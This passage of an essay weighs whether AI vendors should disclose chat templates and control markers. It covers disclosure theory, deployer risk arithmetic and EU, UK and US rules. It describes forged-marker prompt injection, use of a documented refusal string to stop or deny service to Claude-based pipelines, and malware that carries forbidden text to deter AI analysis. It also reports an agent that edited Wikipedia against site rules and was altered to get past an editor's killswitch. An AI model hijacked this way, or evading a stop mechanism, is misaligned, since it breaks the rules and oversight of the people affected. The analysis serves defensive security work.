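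The symmetry also breaks down when a system has a huge number of rare bugs. In Anderson's example, a program has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one of them. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000, so the chance that these include the attacker's bug is about 0.1%. Plain-language injections pose the same problem, but a model has few enough real markers that a defender with the list can test every one. The list doesn't give defenders the same advantage against adaptive attackers, who can search for other spellings of the markers.

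Anderson (2005) complained in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that people had taken the equivalence result as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. Nor is the result a general defence of secrecy for vendors of closed models. It shows where to look for an advantage, and here the vendor's advantage covers its own software and model but not the products its customers build.

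### The string that stopped Claude

Disclosure had a real test when Anthropic documented a string that its API treats specially. Since Claude 4, the API can cut off a reply partway through if a safety classifier flags it. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* told developers to watch for this and to remove the refused turn before going on, or the refusals would continue. It also gave the string, which would trigger a refusal so that developers could test whether their software handled one correctly.

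People soon also used the string to keep language models away. In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr describes adding it to every page of a blog to reduce spam written by language models. Claude ended the conversation when asked about the blog, although the string only worked in certain positions on a page. One reader objected that, because of the post, somebody would now build a tool to remove the string. Aphyr suggested that anyone who wanted to keep the behaviour secret should ask Anthropic to take it out of the documentation. As part of a campaign to keep AI agents away from software projects, a file in DokuWiki's code search disguises the string as a development instruction that begins by asking the reader to count the Rs in it.

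The best-documented case is from Wikipedia. In March 2026 an agent built on Claude was editing articles under the name TomWikiAssist, against the site's rules on AI-written articles. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an editor posted the string and the agent stopped responding. When another editor tried it about a week later, it didn't work, and the agent complained about the attempt. One of the editors found evidence in the public history of the agent's code that its operator had changed the code between the two attempts. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* also reported the use of the "killswitch".

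*The Refusal String Attack (2026)* describes the events from the agent's side. The agent wrote it, so the details deserve some caution. In this account, the agent's scheduled sessions failed every time they fetched its Wikipedia talk page, and finding the cause took twelve hours. The sessions logged usage-policy violations instead of ordinary errors, which suggested that the agent had done something wrong. The fix was a filter that replaces the refusal string before it reaches the model.

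The string that Wikipedia editors used to enforce their rules could also have been used for attacks. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, notes that someone could hide it in a document that a company had submitted for an automated audit. The audit would stop before making any checks, and poorly written software might record it as complete. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, adds that one message containing the string could keep blocking a conversation until somebody removed the message, and that an attacker could tell a product ran on Claude if it reacted to the string.

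Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour as of May 2026. A later version of Anthropic's page no longer provides the string. Anthropic warns there that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so software that only counts errors will miss it.

This case supports the vendor's argument in one respect. The string ended in 64 random hexadecimal digits, so nobody could have guessed it, and everyone who used it depended directly or indirectly on Anthropic's documentation. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, say that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a piece of knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. For the refusal string, this zone included everyone who could paste text into a web page.

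But the string was dangerous because the service acted on it wherever it appeared, including in a stranger's text. If Anthropic had put the test in a separate API request field that only the developer could fill in, it could have published every detail safely. Karpathy's remedy for control tokens works the same way. The documentation also helped defenders. Once the agent's operator knew the cause, they could block the string with a simple filter without waiting for Anthropic.

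Withdrawing the string has not ended similar attacks. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes malware that carries ordinary forbidden text to deter AI tools from examining it. Such text is less predictable than a guaranteed trigger, but attackers don't need a vendor to document it.

### What deployers could do, and how fast fixes spread

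Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in response to a debate about OpenAI's GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full model, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also drew on that field, arguing that attackers would build their own models anyway and that security through obscurity doesn't work.

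Shevlane and Dafoe thought that both sides were relying too much on examples from software. Publishing a software vulnerability often helps defenders because a programmer can write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to everyone. Flaws in other fields are often harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete fix was to replace the whole system of locks, one building at a time.

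They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits human habits, which nobody can patch. In their example, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and the fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice and can hardly stop doing so.

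Chat template weaknesses fall between these examples. When a server turns marker text into control tokens, the flaw is in ordinary software, and the vendor can fix it for every customer at once. When a model follows text that only looks like a user's turn, the failure is more like that of the employee who trusted a familiar voice. The vendor can't fix this quickly, but its task is still easier than changing how everyone responds to phone calls, because it can retrain one model and replace it on its own servers. The table applies the three main variables to these weaknesses and to Anthropic's string.

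| Weakness | Could attackers find it anyway? | Could deployers act on it? | How fast would a fix spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server turns marker text into control tokens | Often, if they can guess the markers | Yes, by filtering the exact markers or changing vendors | At once, when the vendor changes its server |
| Model obeys imitations of its markers | Partly, by using related formats | Partly, by testing and by limiting what the agent can do | When the vendor releases a retrained model |
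| Claude stopped at a documented string | No, the string was impossible to guess | Yes, with one filter | At once, when Anthropic disabled it |

Deployers who know the format can't repair the model, but they can filter, test, compare vendors and decide which actions need a person's approval. In Swire's terms, disclosure helps most when there are many third-party users, no way to inform only the friendly ones, and no hierarchy that can order them all to adopt a defence. The customers of a closed API meet these conditions, except that the vendor can impose some defences on its own servers without telling anyone. In those cases, the vendor should fix the problem before disclosing the format, and customers lose little by not knowing the markers until then.

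Many deployers would never read the documentation, which weakens the case for disclosure. But Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people would work on a solution if the information were published. Companies that sell injection filters and researchers who test models could use a published template on behalf of thousands of deployers, and one good test suite would be enough for many of those deployers.

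Shevlane and Dafoe reject researchers' common argument that publishing their own paper does no harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing, or already has. They would have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A closed vendor therefore can't justify publication just by pointing to similar formats elsewhere. But developers of open-weight models have to publish their templates for the models to work properly, so attackers can borrow from those templates regardless of what closed vendors decide.

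The vendor's argument is strongest for a model that resists everything except exact imitations of markers nobody outside the company has seen. Publishing that template before fixing the model could do real harm, and deployers could do little about it in the short term. The argument is much weaker if the model already follows instructions in borrowed formats. It hardly applies to a statement that the service always encodes marker text as ordinary text, since that tells an attacker only that one method won't work.

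### Reasons that have nothing to do with attackers

A vendor may also have reasons unrelated to security for not disclosing these details. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats the security and competitive motives as largely independent, so a company can keep something secret for commercial reasons even if publishing it would improve security. Companies don't always say which motive they have. Anderson described phones that check whether their battery is genuine and won't charge a competitor's. The check uses a security technique, but it mainly protects the phone maker's battery sales.

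AI companies have good reason to worry about copying, as the 16 million exchanges with Claude show. But the laboratories in that case used distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. They could send ordinary messages through the API and train their own models in any format they liked, so hiding the template would hardly have slowed them down. A template might still reveal an unreleased feature or an unusual way of organising tool calls, and a vendor could reasonably leave those parts out until launch.

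A better reason to withhold the format is to keep the vendor free to change it. If deployers wrote their software around the exact markers, any improvement to the template could break somebody's product, and customers would complain to the vendor. This was a real danger when Azure customers typed ChatML themselves, but a product that sends a list of messages would still run after a change, even if the deployer's filters and tests went out of date. The vendor could also publish the format with a warning that it may change without notice, although some customers would ignore the warning.

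The switch to lists of messages also helps explain why vendors face so little pressure to disclose. Swire observed that companies must share a good deal of information about their systems when those systems have to work together. Deployers no longer need a closed model's template to connect to the model, so they have less reason to ask for the template. But according to Swire, big purchasers often get makers of proprietary software to disclose security information, and companies also disclose a lot when they want their product to become a standard. A bank that spends millions on a model could ask how it handles marker text before signing the contract, while a small firm that builds an email assistant probably couldn't insist on an answer.

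Finally, disclosure might give deployers false confidence. A company might filter every marker on the vendor's list, tell its customers it had solved prompt injection, and then give its agent permission to send money. Some deployers would make this mistake no matter how carefully the vendor worded its warning.

Nondisclosure can also mislead deployers if they test only the wrong markers and every attack fails. A vendor worried about false confidence could publish attack success rates next to the list of markers, including the rate for forged turns that contain no control tokens. A deployer that saw a 40% success rate for those forged turns would be unlikely to think its filter had solved the problem.

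## Partial forms of disclosure, and what current rules require

A vendor could also publish those success rates without disclosing the markers. Several other forms of partial disclosure are possible, and some would give a deployer most of what it needs.

| Option | What a deployer learns | What an attacker learns | Cost to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement of the handling rule | Whether a stranger's text can become a control token | That one method fails, if the rule is safe | Checking every channel, then keeping the promise |
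| Template and markers under a confidentiality agreement | The exact format, for tests and filters | Nothing until somebody leaks it | Contracts, and a format that is hard to replace after a leak |
| Endpoint that shows tokenization | How the server encoded its messages | Most of the template if the endpoint returns every id, much less if it returns a count | A small feature that must run the same code as the live service |
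| Vendor-run test suite | How often attacks in the real format succeed against its own product | Which set-ups are weak, if it can get an account | Computing time, and staff to keep the attacks current |
| Independent audit | Whether an outsider confirmed the rule and the success rates | Little beyond the published findings | Fees, and deep access for the auditor |
| Notice of changes | When to repeat its tests | When old attacks may stop working | Record-keeping |
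| Full publication, for comparison | The exact format | The exact format | Complaints when the format changes, and no way back |

### Letting customers check the handling rule

A vendor can publicly state its handling rule in a sentence or two, including the date from which it applies. Most of the work is making sure the statement is true of every model the vendor still sells. Customers who don't know the markers would largely have to trust the vendor on this.

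An endpoint could let customers check how the server tokenized a request. In the simplest version, the customer would send a list of messages and get back all the token ids. The ids around the customer's text come from the template, so they would also reveal how the template is arranged, though not how its markers are spelled.

A more cautious vendor could return only the number of control tokens that came from message text, which should always be zero. But a customer who guesses a marker wrongly gets a zero even from an unsafe server, and an attacker could try different spellings on such a server until the number rose.

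The vendor could get around the customer's problem by supplying the markers itself. The customer would use a separate request field to choose a position in a message, and the server would insert each of its real markers there in turn. The server would return only the number of markers that became control tokens. Guessing works only on an unsafe server, so the vendor should fix its server before opening such an endpoint.

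### Sharing the template in confidence

Confidentiality gets weaker with every customer who receives the template. Suppose that each customer has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The probability of at least one leak among n customers is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

which is about 10% for 20 customers and 92% for 500. The 0.5% is invented, but a vendor with thousands of customers would need an implausibly low figure to keep its template private for long. An attacker could also sign the agreement.

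So this option suits a small group, such as a few banks or the companies that test models on behalf of others. A small firm wouldn't get the template, but it could pay one of those companies to run a test. Anyone who receives the markers also has to be careful about where to use them, because a filter inside an app on customers' phones would expose the markers to anyone who takes the app apart.

### Tests by the vendor and by outsiders

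For a vendor-run test suite, the deployer would submit its system message, its tool definitions and some sample emails. The vendor would run forged-marker attacks in the model's real format and return the success rates without revealing the attacks. The results would describe the deployer's own agent, unlike those in a system card, which describe an agent the vendor set up. OpenAI already publishes a guide for checking other companies' gpt-oss servers, so there is some precedent for a vendor offering a check that customers can run.

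The vendor would still choose the attacks, and it has an interest in reporting low success rates for them. It also couldn't test code that runs on the deployer's machines, such as the function that escapes an email before it goes to the API. An attacker could submit a copy of someone else's product to find out whether it was worth attacking, so the vendor would have to verify its customers and limit the number of runs.

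An independent auditor with access to the vendor's servers could go further by feeding raw token ids to a closed model and repeating the comparison that Zhan and colleagues made on open ones. Deployers would then know how much protection the handling rule gives on the model they rent. The findings would go out of date when the vendor changed the template, so an audit is much more useful if the vendor also announces changes. A notice can be as brief as "We changed the input formatting of this model on June 3."

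### The email assistant's decisions

Suppose a small company sells the email assistant. The company has to decide what to filter, what the assistant may do, when to ask the customer for approval, and which vendor to use.

Whether the company needs to filter depends almost entirely on the handling rule. If the rule is safe, the company can drop its filters for guessed markers; otherwise, it needs the real list of markers or a different vendor.

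Permissions should depend least on disclosure. Under ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, a system's permissions should be "only provided as required for functionality". A company that follows this rule would not let the assistant forward a whole inbox, however well the model did in tests, because hardly any customer needs that.

Approval is where success rates matter. Let m be the number of malicious emails per month, p the chance that one of them hijacks the assistant, d the share of bad requests that customers notice when the assistant asks them, L the loss from one bad action, and c the monthly cost of asking. Approval is worth its cost if

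m · p · d · L > c, or p > c / (m · d · L)

Suppose the company's customers receive a total of 50 malicious emails a month. They would have to approve 2,000 actions, which would cost €250 at 15 seconds per action and €30 an hour. To begin with, assume that they notice every bad request (d = 1). The threshold then depends on the action.

If forwarding a confidential message would cause a loss of €10,000, requiring approval is worth its cost when p is above 0.05%. The company would need about 6,000 attacks without a success to be 95% confident that p is below that threshold. Even the 0.41% that Digital Applied reported for Claude Fable 5 on coding tasks is about eight times the threshold, although those attacks adapted to the model and most real ones won't. Whatever the vendor discloses, the company should keep requiring approval for forwarding unless somebody runs a very large test.

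Filing an email in the wrong folder causes a loss of €2, so requiring approval would cost more than it saved even if every attack succeeded. Here too, no disclosure would change the decision about whether to require approval.

For sending a reply, with a loss of €200, the threshold is 2.5%. About 120 failed attacks would be enough to show a lower rate, and a small company can run that many. But if the model resists every format except its own, as GLM-4.5 did, 120 attacks in borrowed formats would all fail, and the company would switch off approval for a product that anyone with the right template could hijack. The template, a vendor-run test suite or an auditor's figures would prevent that mistake. A statement of the handling rule wouldn't, because a model can follow forged markers even when they reach it as ordinary text.

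The figures are made up. People who approve requests all day stop reading them, and if customers notice only half of the bad requests, each threshold doubles. This makes approval less worthwhile and is a reason to cut the assistant's permissions instead of adding more approval prompts.

After each notice of a change, the company could turn approval for replies back on until the model had resisted the 120 attacks again.

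To choose a vendor, the company needs answers it can compare. It can easily compare two vendors' handling rules, or two audits that used the same attacks. Success rates from two vendors' own test suites are hard to compare unless both suites use the same attacks.

### "Format of inputs and outputs" in the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the company has a legal right to some information about the model. The AI Act calls a firm that builds a product on someone else's general-purpose model a downstream provider. Article 53(1)(b) requires the model's provider to give such firms documentation, and *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents. One item is the modality and "format of inputs and outputs". Another repeats this and adds their maximum size, such as the length of the context window.

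The annex doesn't define "format", so the word can be read broadly or narrowly. The broad reading requires the provider to give downstream firms the template, because the annex covers the model rather than the API, and the model's input is a stream of tokens arranged by the template. The Act's drafters also wanted these firms to have a good understanding of the models they use, which is hard to reconcile with hiding how a model distinguishes a firm's text from anyone else's.

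On the narrow reading, "format" covers only what a programmer has to know to connect to the model, as do the terms beside it, modality and maximum size. For that purpose, the input is a list of messages with roles and content, so an ordinary API reference would be enough. This is the more natural reading of the words, and a vendor would certainly argue for it.

Neither reading clearly covers the handling rule. The closest item in Annex XII is a description of how the model interacts with "software that is not part of the model itself". A lawyer could argue that the vendor's server and tokenizer are such software, but the phrase fits tools and devices better. The annex does not explicitly mention templates, control tokens, untrusted text or prompt injection.

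### What the Code of Practice adds

Most large vendors will use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show that it complies with the transparency rules in some other way.

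The code comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, in which the vendor ticks boxes for text, images, audio and video and enters a maximum size for each. The form has no field for input format, so it covers less than Annex XII, even on the narrow reading of the annex. It does have a field for the technical means of integrating the model, with a recommended length of 100 words. A vendor could state its handling rule there in one sentence, but could also complete the form properly without mentioning it.

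The same gap affects notices of changes. Signatories promise to update the documentation when the information in it changes and to keep old versions for ten years. A new template changes none of the listed information, so a vendor could replace its template without updating the form.

The code's best provision for the small company is the right to request more information. As reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, the code commits signatories to provide additional information, normally within 14 days, if a downstream firm needs it for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" relevant to integrating the model. The company could ask its vendor whether text in a tool result can ever become a control token. It would be hard to argue that the answer is irrelevant to the model's limitations, or that a plain yes or no is a trade secret.

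This commitment has an exception for trade secrets, which a vendor would probably invoke if the company asked for the whole template. The information must also be necessary for a good understanding "and to enable those downstream providers to comply with their obligations" under the Act. If a firm has to meet both conditions, the provider of an ordinary email assistant has a weak claim, because the Act places few duties on it. A company that uses a model to score job applicants would have a stronger claim, since the Act treats such systems as high-risk, but the EU has postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2, 2027.

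Experts quoted by MLex, apparently while the code was still in draft, thought its transparency measures were not enough for downstream firms to meet the high-risk rules. The final form does not resolve that concern for input handling.

### What the AI Office can enforce now

The documentation duties have applied since August 2, 2025, to models that entered the EU market on or after that date. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. The office can demand documents, obtain access to a model, order corrections, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of older models generally have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

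The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It has also opened a channel for downstream firms to report model providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In December 2026 the small company can therefore complain if its vendor supplies no documentation. A complaint that the documentation leaves out the template would depend on the AI Office adopting the broad reading of "format".

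The AI Office's access to models may matter more than the required documentation. Its staff could examine a closed API's handling rule directly, without the vendor publishing anything. This would help deployers only if the Office published its findings or required the vendor to fix any problems.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software that connects to a device or network. It appears to fit prompt injection better than the AI Act does. Under point 8(f) of Annex II, reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*, the maker of a product meant for integration into other products must supply "the information necessary for the integrator to comply" with the security requirements. A handling rule could easily count as this kind of information.

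However, a closed API usually isn't a product under this law. On July 27, 2026, the Commission adopted non-binding guidance on the Act's scope. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Act covers an app that a user installs on a phone, but not software that runs remotely and that the user only accesses, unless that software supports a covered product's functions.

The small company has to meet the Act's requirements if it sells its assistant as a phone app. The model behind the app seems to count as somebody else's component. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, which describes an earlier draft of the guidance, says that an outside service the manufacturer neither designed nor commissioned is treated much like a third-party component. The manufacturer must assess the risks and exercise due diligence. It must also tell its users about "any known or foreseeable circumstance"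 that could lead to significant cybersecurity risks, and prompt injection is certainly foreseeable in an app that reads strangers' email.

So the company will have to assess and describe a risk that depends partly on the vendor's server, without a matching right under this Act to find out how the server works. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a product includes any remote processing that its manufacturer designed and that it needs to function. If the vendor has its own phone app, the Act would therefore probably cover the vendor's servers when they handle requests from that app, but not when they handle requests from the small company's.

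Most of these obligations do not apply yet. The security requirements and the duty to inform users take effect on December 11, 2027. Since September 11, 2026, however, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. If criminals used forged markers to take over the company's app, it might already have to report this to the authorities. The Commission has indicated that it may issue guidance on how this Act and the AI Act fit together. That guidance could usefully settle whether a manufacturer's due diligence entitles it to answers from a model vendor.

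### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. The code is voluntary, and the government intended it from the start as the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European standards body. The code is meant to cover deployers like the small company. The first scenario in Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* is a chatbot built on an outside provider's API, for example by a small shop that wants to answer customers' questions.

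ETSI adopted the resulting standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until September 30, 2026, to publish it. The standard doesn't bind anyone by itself, but a customer can write it into a contract. It calls the deployer a "system operator". In ETSI standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

The standard has no provision on templates or control tokens. Some of its general requirements come close:

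- Developers "shall apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs" when they design a model, so far as they have access to them. This favours a safe handling rule, but doesn't oblige the vendor to describe it.
- If a developer can't resolve a security threat, it "shall" tell system operators, so that they can take it into account in their own threat models. A vendor that knows its model obeys forged turns, and has no fix, would have to warn its customers.
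- Developers "should" share the findings of their tests with system operators. They "should" also keep a log of changes to system prompts and other configuration, but ETSI adds only that they "can" make it available. Notice of changes is therefore optional.

The requirement to report unresolved threats is the most useful of these to the small company because it covers the model's weakness as well as the server's. A vendor could meet it by publishing how often forged turns succeed, while keeping every marker private.

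Other provisions favour secrecy. Developers should check that a model's outputs don't let customers "reverse engineer non-public aspects of the model". ETSI thus accepts that some aspects will stay private, and a vendor could keep its template private and still conform. But a company that deploys a model that isn't well documented must justify that choice in writing and share the justification with its users. ETSI suggests the lack of another supplier as a possible reason. If enough deployers had to write such justifications, vendors might find it easier to publish the missing details.

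### NIST's request for information

In the United States, NIST was still collecting evidence on the security of AI agents on January 8, when it published a request for information (NIST, 2026). It noted that its own researchers had demonstrated the risk of agent hijacking. It also said that organisations had begun to use both established security practices, such as giving an agent no more privileges than it needs, and new defences, such as the instruction hierarchy.

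A request for information creates no duties, so the small company can't enforce it against its vendor. But guidance that recommends an instruction hierarchy could reasonably also recommend that vendors state how they prevent a stranger's text from getting a higher-priority label.
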